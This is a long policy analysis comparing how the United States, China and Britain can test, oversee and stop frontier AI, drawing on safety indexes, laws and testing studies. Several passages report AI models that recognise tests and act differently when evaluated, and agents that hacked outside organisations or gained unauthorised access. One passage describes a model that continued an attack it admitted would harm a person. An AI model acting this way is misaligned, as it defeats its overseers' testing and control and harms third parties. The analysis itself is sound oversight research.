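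The usual contrast also compares the Chinese government with American companies. Chan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI too, and the American government, like the Chinese one, wants its country's AI to spread around the world. Comparing officials with officials and laboratories with laboratories would probably make the two countries look more alike.

The answer matters for safety capacity because it affects what each country's overseers look for. If Chinese officials mainly expect useful tools, they may become good at checking hospital software and pay less attention to systems that might escape human control. That would be reasonable if Chinese laboratories shared the officials' aims, but dangerous if the laboratories were trying to build something the officials did not expect.

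### What "safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese for "seat belt" and in the name of the Ministry of State Security. English has no everyday word for both, so translators have to choose, and their choice can change what a reader thinks a document is about.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists several documents from the same national standards committee, including the "AI Safety Governance Framework" and "Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". Both Chinese titles use the word *anquan*, which is translated as "safety" in the first and "security" in the second. A reader who knew only the English titles might wrongly assume that the first document is about alignment and the second is about protection from hackers. The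 framework covers many risks, including help with building weapons and loss of human control. The requirements cover 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, unfair commercial practices, forbidden content and unreliable service.

The same word also covers political control. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a "security assessment" before release. They must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. Counting the whole assessment as safety work would give China credit for censorship, but dismissing it all as censorship would overlook some real checks and a legal power to keep a model off the market.

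That power might have other uses. Zhang and colleagues think China could extend its existing assessments to more severe risks. This seems easier legally than technically, since an inspector who can recognise a forbidden political answer cannot necessarily tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

The English word "safety" is also imprecise. Under the heading "AI safety", Chan discusses cyberattacks, faked videos and biological weapons, which are mostly cases of people misusing AI that does what they ask, not of misalignment. A comparison is more reliable if it ignores the labels and sorts each country's rules by the harm they are meant to prevent: misaligned systems, misuse, attacks on the systems themselves, or banned content.

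### Does a missing policy mean missing capacity?

Leading American AI companies publish frontier safety policies, in which they commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities and taking set precautions if a model crosses a threshold. An analyst who looked for such policies in China and found few might conclude that China has little safety capacity.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. It calls China's safety culture "deficient" despite the government's regulations, and says this is probably a greater source of catastrophic risk than weak diplomacy or weak industry forums. It also recommends that the United States extend its lead instead of counting on agreements with Beijing. A poor view of Chinese safety culture supports that policy, which is a reason to check the evidence for that view separately.

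Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The second result is stronger evidence because it measures what the model did rather than what the company published. But it measures only resistance to misuse, not how well the model pursues its developers' aims when nobody is trying to trick it, or whether anyone in China could shut it down.

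Zhang and colleagues looked at the Chinese state's system for managing emergencies, which an analyst searching for company policies would miss. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and rebuilding. The government has used this system for natural disasters and epidemics. In February 2025 it added AI to the national list of dangers to monitor and prevent, which also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

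Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including for alignment. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. If so, a count of published evaluations would have left out these tests. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that they meant other developers to adopt. It is much like an American company's policy, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

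All this does not prove strong capacity either. The emergency guidelines and the company pledges are not binding, and having a written plan does not mean anyone has practised it. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, say that the rules are mainly about harmful content and security, and that measures to prevent catastrophes remain underdeveloped. They recommend that China require frontier safety policies by law. They evidently see the lack of such policies as a gap, but in a system that already has inspectors, reporting procedures and emergency plans. CNAS may therefore be right about habits inside Chinese companies even though the state has more capacity than the companies' publications suggest. Records of officials delaying or refusing a model because of a dangerous ability would be better evidence of that capacity than either side's documents.

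A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about the United States. The analyst might look for a national register of AI models and a comprehensive federal law, find neither, and conclude that nobody oversees American AI. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death. Analysts in Beijing could also make the opposite error. According to CNAS, China has encouraged a fear among developing countries that strict safety rules are a way to hold them back. Chinese officials may believe this about American motives or may say it only because it is useful, and an American analyst who assumed either without evidence would be repeating one of the mistakes of 1976.

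## What should be compared when the subject is AI safety?

A military analyst compares missiles with the missile defences they would have to get through. Safety capacity has no such opponent abroad, because an inspector in Washington has to find faults in models that American companies have built, not defeat an inspector in Beijing. The inspector's skill, access and legal powers should therefore be compared with how hard it is to find faults in those models.

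This leaves two comparisons. The first is between a country's safety capacity and the demands of the AI it builds and uses, which shows whether the country can keep up. The second is between its safety capacity and a rival's, which shows which country has more. A country can have more safety capacity than its rival and still not have enough to keep up with its own AI.

Model theft is an exception. When a foreign intelligence service tries to copy a company's model, the company's security faces a human opponent, so the usual military comparison works.

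### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that country A releases 50 frontier models in a year and tests 40 of them before deployment, while country B releases 20 and tests 18. A tests more models, but B tests a larger share of its models (90% against 80%) and releases fewer untested ones (two against ten). Either country could truthfully claim to be ahead, depending on the measure.

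Now suppose testers in both countries spend ten weeks on each model they test. A's models can do longer and more varied tasks, so testing one as thoroughly as one of B's would take 20 weeks. A's testers have worked 400 weeks in total, enough to test only 20 of the 50 models that thoroughly. A's real coverage is therefore 40%, while B's is still 90%.

A still has the larger testing force. If the countries swapped models, A's testers could check all 20 of B's in 200 weeks, half the time they have, while B's testers, with 180 weeks, could properly check only nine of A's 50. B can check a larger share of its own models, but A could check a larger share if both countries had the same ones. Someone worried about an accident in A next year, or a hospital in B that runs one of A's models, should look at the share of A's models that A can properly check, which is 40%.

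The verdict could change again if A's untested releases were minor updates and B's two were its most powerful models. A good measure of coverage would give more weight to more capable or more widely used models, though analysts would disagree about how much.

### The parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity includes more than testing before release. There is no agreed list of its parts, but the seven below cover most of what a country needs to find a fault and act on it. Nobody appears to have tried these measures together on real countries.

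| Part | Usable measure | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Research and skilled people | Number of people who can run a serious test of a frontier model, and how many work independently of its developer | Papers and job titles are easier to count than skill |
| Access to models | How deeply, and for how long, outside testers can examine a model | The agreement may exclude the systems that matter most |
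| Evaluation | Share of frontier releases tested before deployment, weighted by capability and use | A poor test counts as much as a good one |
| Legal power to delay or stop | Whether officials have used the power or rehearsed using it | Frequent stops may mean good inspectors or bad models |
| Incident reporting and response | Time from the first sign of a fault to understanding it and fixing it | Nobody can time an incident that nobody noticed |
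| Security against theft | Results of independent attempts to break in | Companies usually keep the results secret, and a real thief may leave no trace |
| Speed at which findings change practice | Share of serious findings that led to a change, and how long it took | Developers may fix the easy problems first |

Counts of highly cited papers, which Schmid and colleagues used for military technology, would miss companies' unpublished work on frontier models. A headcount would miss differences in how much access evaluators have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, describes the first assessment of this kind. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. With unusually good access, that person found several previously unknown weaknesses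 in the company's internal monitoring.

Most outside testers send a model questions over the internet and study the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a four-level scale that could help to compare access. At the lowest level, auditors work mainly this way for a few weeks or months. At the third, they can examine the model's internal workings over several years and look into any area of concern. An assessor could record the level that each country's testers actually reach. Working on site does not guarantee access to the model. In the summer of 2026, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents had hacked another company, but they could not query the model involved.

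Giving outside testers more access can weaken security, because each tester is another person who might leak secrets or lose a password. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by having testers work on site with the company's own devices. A country that let no outsiders in might score well for security and badly for access, so adding the two scores would hide the choice it had made.

Legal powers are easy to find in statutes, but it is hard to tell from the text how well they would work. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call an untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact". They give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also distrust simple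 counts of how often a power to stop something was used, and prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

The authority to stop an AI system is also useless if stopping it would do too much harm. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) imagines a hospital whose oversight committee has full formal authority to suspend an AI system, but suspending it would put patients at risk because the hospital has no safe way to work without it.

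Incident counts are especially misleading. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Before the search, it would have counted none of these cases. A country that reports many incidents may have worse models, or it may have searched more thoroughly.

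Response time is a better measure, at least for incidents that somebody has noticed. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An assessor could track whether such delays, about two months in this case, get shorter from one incident to the next.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a company builds three models a year and the only qualified team can check two, the backlog of unchecked models grows by one a year, however good the checks are. They use "review debt" for the related problem of starting on a new model before anyone has properly assessed the last one's problems. They treat the two times as a possible warning sign rather than a test of whether a review was adequate,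 since a review's length doesn't establish its quality. Companies could also cheat by counting build time from after the work actually began.

### From resources to working safeguards

Countries often announce funding, papers and institutes, but these are inputs. Tran calls the gap between having resources and being able to use them the "conversion problem". For example, a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them, or researchers may find a fault but have no way to make a developer fix it.

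A country's AI safety budget is a poor substitute for a record of the faults its developers have fixed. Suppose one country spends $100 million on AI safety and its researchers find 50 serious faults, but they can only publish their findings, and developers fix five. Another country spends $20 million and finds 15 faults, but its officials can order repairs, and developers fix 12. The second country has removed more than twice as many faults, despite spending less and finding fewer.

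Tran distinguishes between evidence that a body exists, evidence that it operates, and evidence that it has changed something. A law creating an AI inspectorate shows only that the inspectorate exists. Inspection reports show that it carries out inspections. The best evidence would be a record tracing a single fault from the inspector who found it, to the official who ordered a change, to the altered system.

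An assessor has to check why an organisation changed or cancelled a project. Tran points out that the reason may be a price rise or a budget cut rather than a discovery that the project was unsafe. A country may also have a good procedure that it has not yet needed. Where there are no records, Tran treats the capacity as unresolved rather than absent.

### No accepted test of alignment

Repairing known faults does not show that a model is aligned, and there is no test that researchers and governments accept as proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It judges current methods unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave.

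Testers cannot try every use of a model, and results can also depend on the software around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same added software raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. This is a particular problem for countries that import AI, because the developer has probably not tested the model in the form a foreign hospital uses.

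A harder problem is that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. If every test contains a clue that it is a test, such a model gets the same perfect score as an aligned one, and more tests of the same kind will not separate them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this result, assuming that testers see only a model's behaviour and that the model can detect a test and act accordingly. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model to comply when a prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the prompt did not. This shows that such a model is possible, but not that any company has released one.

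Frontier models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families compared, so this problem for safety testing may be getting worse.

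A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that suggest a real effect: when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it misbehaved covertly more often. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour.

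In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the exercise during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Anthropic's later models took fewer harmful actions than Mythos 5, or none, but they were also much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested. The institute's researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. An analyst comparing countries would have the same difficulty with any national figure that improved from one year to the next.

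Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. In replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it told researchers, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person.

Vishwarupe and colleagues show how misleading a test result could be. Suppose a regulator allows a model to misbehave up to 10% of the time in ordinary use, and approves one that misbehaves in 5% of tests. If the rate in ordinary use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, the approved model misbehaves 25% of the time, far over the limit. The same gap could reverse a comparison of countries. If a rival country's model misbehaves in 8% of tests but only 9% of the time in ordinary use, the model with the better test result is much more dangerous.

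A law that requires testing would not remove this difficulty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls compulsory testing necessary but not sufficient if a model can hide its capabilities. Some researchers instead propose safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment and notes that none of it has been formally peer reviewed, so safety cases have no settled standard either.

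Evidence from inside a model might eventually help, because Santos-Grueiro's result applies only to testers who see nothing but behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues caution that such evidence usually requires the developer's cooperation and that the methods are still uncertain. A country whose testers have deep access to models is therefore better placed to use a good test of alignment if somebody invents one.

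### What an assessor can still diagnose

Safety tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say this conclusion holds even if the model behaves differently elsewhere. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model does this in ordinary use, and the rate may be above a safe limit even when test results put it below. An assessor can therefore compare the serious failures that each country's testers have found, how they found them and what happened next.

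To compare the models themselves, testers would have to give both countries' models the same test in the same way. Small differences in procedure may matter. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British institute used an AI auditor instructed to draw the model into sabotage, then ran another version without those instructions. Comparing one country's result from the first version with another's from the second would be unfair.

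Oversight and control are easier to check than alignment, because evaluators can test whether people can stop a model without knowing whether it is aligned. An inspector can ask a power company to shut down an AI system on an ordinary day and time how long the company takes to restore normal service without it. Evaluators can also plant known faults and count how many the overseers find. Faults that a model hides well might be harder to find, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what the overseers would notice.

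An accurate table of alignment results would give each model one of three entries: "serious fault found", "no serious fault found under these conditions" or "not tested". It would not list any model as "aligned". It would also need to state what access the testers had, since "no serious fault found" means much less after a week of questioning the model than after a year of testing inside the company.

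The balance between countries would still depend on the scenario. If the danger is a fault that ordinary tests can reveal, country B's 90% coverage is an advantage. If the fault appears only six months after release, that coverage helps little, and the better-placed country is the one that notices quickly, has the legal power to act and has practised working without the system. If foreign spies have stolen the model, the developer's country cannot switch off their copy, and the relevant strength is its security before the theft.

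## What do existing country comparisons measure?

Several organisations publish comparisons of how countries govern AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), released in November by the World Internet Conference, is probably the closest to a comparison of safety capacity. The conference is an international organisation founded in 2022 and based in Beijing. Its report assesses how well prepared 24 countries are for the risks of non-military frontier AI, including the United States, China and Britain.

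Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Every institution in the writing group is in Beijing. The wider list of contributors includes the British Standards Institution and several Chinese AI companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, but no American developer of frontier models. This put the assessors in an awkward position on some questions, though it is not evidence of bias. For instance, they had to decide whether each country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent, and Zeng's institute is a candidate for China's.

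The writing group says that its results are not a "judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". It gives no country a total score, lists countries in its charts by income group and then alphabetically, and doesn't name any of them when discussing the results. The assessment is therefore more useful for finding out which safeguards are common than for judging whether the United States is ahead of China.

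### How the scoring works

The assessment has six dimensions, which range from legal institutions to international cooperation. They contain 22 indicators, made up of 130 yes-or-no conditions. Researchers searched public sources, such as laws, official announcements and companies' technical documents, for evidence that each country met each condition by 31 August 2026. For actions such as enforcement and emergency exercises, they looked for records from January 2024 onwards.

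Each country then gets one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. The tier depends on which conditions a country meets, not on how many. Indicator 2.1, on safety research, has six:

1. There is a national AI safety institute, laboratory or research programme.
2. The government has dedicated funding for AI safety research.
3. The government or a national institution has published a method, list of categories or framework for assessing AI risks.
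4. The government or a national institution has released a report on AI safety or risk since 2024.
5. Domestic institutions have published AI safety research since 2024.
6. Domestic institutions take part in international safety research or joint tests.

A country that meets the first four conditions is in tier S. Tier A requires the institute and the official report, plus either the funding or the framework. Tier B requires at least one of the institute, the framework and the report. A country with none of these three is in tier C if it meets condition 5 or 6, and otherwise in tier D.

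A country with a national institute of five staff, a small grant programme, a published framework and one official report would be in tier S. A country whose universities and companies publish 500 good papers on AI safety a year and join international tests would be in tier C if its government did nothing except pay for some of the research. It would rank below a country that has only an official list of risk categories. These rules are a reasonable way to judge whether a state has organised itself to study AI risk, but a poor guide to how much anyone has learned.

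### Many countries set standards and few have stopped an AI system

The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The share of countries that reach these tiers varies widely between indicators.

| Indicator | What tier A requires | Countries in tier A or S |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | A national AI standard, full membership of the international AI standards committee, and a certification scheme, recent standards work or a plan | About two-thirds |
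| Safety research | A national institute or programme, a recent official report, and either funding or a risk framework | Nearly half |
| Incident response | An emergency plan that covers AI, a recent exercise or real response, and evidence of coordination, review or recovery | About 40% |
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of officials handling a specific incident | About a quarter |
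| Risk mitigation and deployment control | Arrangements to stop or withdraw a system, a recent case of officials doing so or restricting one, and either an approval or filing rule or required safeguards with published test records | About a fifth |

The last two rows may differ by a single country, since a quarter of 24 is six and a fifth is about five. High-income countries were better prepared overall. The lower-income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to support a general conclusion about poorer countries.

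Governments may be good at writing standards and bad at controlling AI, but tier A is also much easier to reach for standards than for deployment control. A country can reach it for standards without testing any AI system, by joining the international committee, adopting one of its standards unchanged and publishing a plan for more. For deployment control, tier A requires a case since 2024 in which officials suspended, withdrew or restricted an AI system, so a government that has full legal powers but has had no occasion to use them cannot rise above tier B.

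Requiring a real case makes sense, since a power that nobody has used may not work. But the condition can be met whatever the officials' reason for acting. Decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities count, so a regulator that suspended a chatbot for mishandling personal data would meet it just as fully as one that found a dangerous ability. Apparently, so would a regulator that removed a product for forbidden political content.

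The indicators also do not directly measure whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its model, and none records how long officials or developers take to fix a fault.

### What to do when the evidence is missing

If the researchers found no evidence that a country met a condition, they recorded a "no". They acknowledge that the arrangement might exist anyway, but the "no" can still lower the country's tier. A country that publishes little may therefore look less prepared than it is.

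*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a method for comparing the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. Evaluators compile a dated list of official laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, then score these documents against 25 criteria, each divided into smaller parts. They cite the provision behind every score. A score of 1 means the provision is absent, 2 vague, 3 partial, 4 clear and 5 fully specified. If a search cannot settle whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks that part "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average.

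Suppose a criterion has four equally weighted parts, and a country scores 4 on three of them while evidence on the fourth is missing. Under this method the country gets 4, with a note that evaluators could score only 75% of the parts. If they had scored the missing part as absent, the country would get (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4, or 3.25. Treating missing evidence as absence penalises countries that publish little, but leaving it out can reward a government for concealing its weakest policy. Leaving it out is still better if the percentage always appears beside the score, because readers can then see how much is missing.

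Prabhakar and colleagues also separate a rule's legal force from its detail. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 on legal force, and Singapore's voluntary framework would score 2. The framework might still describe good practice more clearly than a broadly worded law.

The overall score is less useful for comparing safety. By default, it is the average of five category scores. Only one category is mainly about safety, and another covers social benefits, innovation and economic growth. A country that scores 2 for safety and 4 for everything else gets 3.6 overall, which is higher than the 3.4 for a country that scores 5 for safety and 3 for everything else. Prabhakar and colleagues anticipate this problem and advise readers to start with the category scores. They have not yet applied the method to any country's full set of policies, so nobody knows how closely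 two evaluators would agree.

### From a rule on paper to a correction

A high score under this framework shows that a country has written good rules. Prabhakar and colleagues make no claim about whether those rules are enforced. Tran went further and looked for evidence that institutions in the United States, China and France operate and have an effect, as well as exist.

Tran's review compared three countries using five conditions for "collective learning capacity". Institutions have to recognise and keep what they learn, pass it on to others, protect people who raise problems, give somebody the authority to order a correction, and preserve a workable alternative to the system in use. Tran found plenty of evidence about resources and formal arrangements in all three countries, but very little that followed a particular complaint through to a decision and a completed correction. The review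 relied on 72 selected references and emphasised English-language sources, so better records may exist, especially in Chinese.

The World Internet Conference's 130 conditions cover all three kinds of evidence. Many require only that something exists, such as a law, an institute or a plan. Others require signs of operation, such as a published inspection or an emergency exercise. Very few come close to requiring a traced correction. One requires a government to have acted on auditors' recommendations about its own use of AI, and another requires records of a system's recovery or of a check that the repair worked. A country can reach tier A on the relevant indicators without meeting either condition.

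### Do capability indexes measure safety?

The *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, combines 42 indicators to compare 36 countries. The indicators fall into eight groups, which Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) listed as research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India.

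Stanford HAI's tool hardly measures safety. Its closest groups of indicators are responsible AI and policy, and the examples Stanford and its reviewers mention are the amount of responsible AI research and the number of AI laws passed. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* gives America's lead in publishing responsible AI research as one reason it ranked first in the 2024 edition. Three papers describing the same fault would raise that publication count whether or not the developer fixed the fault.

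The Stanford score combines AI models with investment, education and many other factors, using weights chosen by a panel of experts, so a large gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in model capability. China's score is less than half of America's, but Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models only about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones.

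Other titles can mislead too. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which Tran analyses, measures how ready countries are to adopt AI. Its 2023 scores were 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. The Government AI Readiness Index assesses whether 195 governments can use AI for public benefit. A country could score well on both by using AI in every ministry, even if no one could switch that AI off.

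Some governance indexes also include capability. In July 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre backed by the Chinese and Shanghai governments, ranked 40 countries on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. According to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), the United States came first and China second, and China's highest score was for inclusiveness. The centre's decision to rank the United States above China is some evidence against simple favouritism. But an American centre might not have made inclusiveness one of the four criteria, and a centre concerned only with safety would have left out capability.

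### What a net assessor would miss

Marshall objected to lists of forces because they did not show how those forces would fare against an opponent. A list of safeguards has a similar fault if nobody compares the safeguards with the AI they have to deal with. The World Internet Conference's assessment applies the same 130 conditions to Ethiopia and the United States, although American companies build many of the world's most capable models. The same tier could be ample for Ethiopia and far too low for the United States.

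The conference does take a step towards scenarios by matching five types of risk with relevant indicators. The indicators for catastrophic risks include safety research, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), deployment control, independent verification and cross-border warnings. For each type of risk, the conference then averages the share of countries in tier S or A across the matching indicators. This average can't show whether the same countries have all the necessary safeguards. Suppose 12 of the 24 countries can detect a dangerous model and 12 can stop one. The average is 50% whether the same 12 countries can do both or no country can. An assessor working through a scenario would notice the difference, because the people who detect a dangerous model have to alert people who can stop it.

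Asymmetries between countries are also hard to capture with a single set of conditions. Only a developer's published safety tests can raise its country's tier, so Chinese companies may do more testing than their country gets credit for. EU law counts for France, Germany and Italy alike, although some of their national authorities may enforce it better than others. State laws may count for the United States, even though a California law does not protect Texans from a system used only in Texas.

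Indexes should be better at measuring trends. Bracken's finding about Chinese missiles facing Taiwan came from comparing simple counts 20 years apart, and the World Internet Conference plans to publish its report every year. But many of the report's conditions can be met by any action since January 2024. If later editions keep that starting date, a single suspension in 2024 will still count in 2030, and countries may appear to improve because old records accumulate. Counting only actions from the previous two years would avoid this.

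### The case for indexes

The best argument for an index is that other people can check it. If an index records that a country has no official channel for reporting AI incidents, anyone who finds the channel can prove it wrong. An experienced analyst's judgment that a country's inspectors are timid is harder to check, because a critic may not even know what evidence would count against it. Much of the Office of Net Assessment's work was also secret.

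Numbers alone do not provide this advantage. The KGB's model of Soviet and American power contained many numbers, but outsiders could not question any of them because the model was secret.

The World Internet Conference publishes every condition and tier rule, so another team could repeat the work. Its researchers recorded the document, date and web address behind each judgment, but the published report does not include those records. A reader who doubts a tier has to guess which of the 3,120 judgments (24 countries times 130 conditions) to dispute. The conference says that researchers reviewed the evidence, but it gives no figure for how often they agreed.

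Prabhakar and colleagues set a higher standard, asking evaluators to score separately, measure their agreement before any discussion, and keep the original scores. For two evaluators they recommend weighted kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance and treats 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. In the simpler, unweighted version, if two people agree on 80% of items and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

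Indexes can also cover countries that few net assessors would study, since a net assessment usually compares two countries and 24 countries form 276 pairs. An official in Thailand may learn more from seeing which safeguards other countries have than from a detailed study of the United States and China. An index is useful even for a large country if it shows that the country lacks a basic power.

Governments may do whatever raises their tier with the least effort. Publishing a list of risk categories can lift a country from tier C to tier B for safety research, while a good institute takes years to build. Conditions that require a real case are harder to meet with documents alone, but a regulator might suspend something trivial to meet them.

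A net assessor could use an index much as Marshall used the yearly lists of armed forces, which he found very useful but incomplete. In the World Internet Conference's results, about five of the 24 countries have arrangements for stopping an AI system and officials who have recently suspended, withdrawn or restricted one. An assessor should examine those cases next to find out who noticed the problem, how long officials took to act, and whether the developer fixed it.

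## What would a comparison of the United States, China and Britain show today?

None of the three countries leads in every part of safety capacity. American companies build the strongest models and have sometimes stopped their own work over safety, but the government's testers need those companies' consent. The Chinese government can legally keep a model off its home market, though it is unclear whether it has ever done so because of a dangerous ability. Britain has very good government testers, but foreign companies make nearly all the models they test.

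These judgments illustrate the method using public evidence from 2025 and 2026 and are not a finished net assessment. A real assessment team would also use secret intelligence and talk to inspectors and engineers in each country.

| Question | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine a frontier model before release? | A federal centre, if the developer agrees | Regulators, by law, for many public services | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
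| Who can stop or delay one? | Mainly the developer | The developer or the state | Mainly a foreign developer |
| What happens after an incident? | Developers investigate and sometimes publish; California requires reports | Non-binding state guidelines set out a response | The institute investigates incidents in its own tests |
| How fast do findings change practice? | Months, in the best-documented case | Little public evidence | It depends on foreign developers |

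### How far ahead are American models?

Chinese models were probably about four to eight months behind the best American ones in the first half of 2026. The most detailed public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some tests that were not public.

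CAISI assigns each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between them. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

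By June the gap was smaller. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the new model from the Beijing company Z.ai roughly matched an American model from the previous December. In cyber skills it matched one from February.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3% in October. That could be consistent with a gap of several months, because the percentage difference depends on how hard the test is. On one set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When CAISI asked them to rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Neither source is neutral, since China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and CAISI's duties include promoting American dominance of international standards. The gap in months is more useful for safety, because it roughly shows how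 long Americans have to study a dangerous ability before a Chinese model has it too.

Britain has no company of its own at this level. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.

### Who can examine a model before release?

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published tests carry the name CAISI.

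The centre's powers are modest. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists voluntary agreements, evaluations and help with voluntary standards, but no power to demand a model or block its release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

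The centre's tests cover only part of the problem. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) explained that the centre checks for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. These checks mostly concern what a model could help someone do. The centre also looks for hidden malicious behaviour, but its description mentions this only for rivals' systems. A misaligned American model might therefore attract little attention if it had no unusual abilities in the tested areas.

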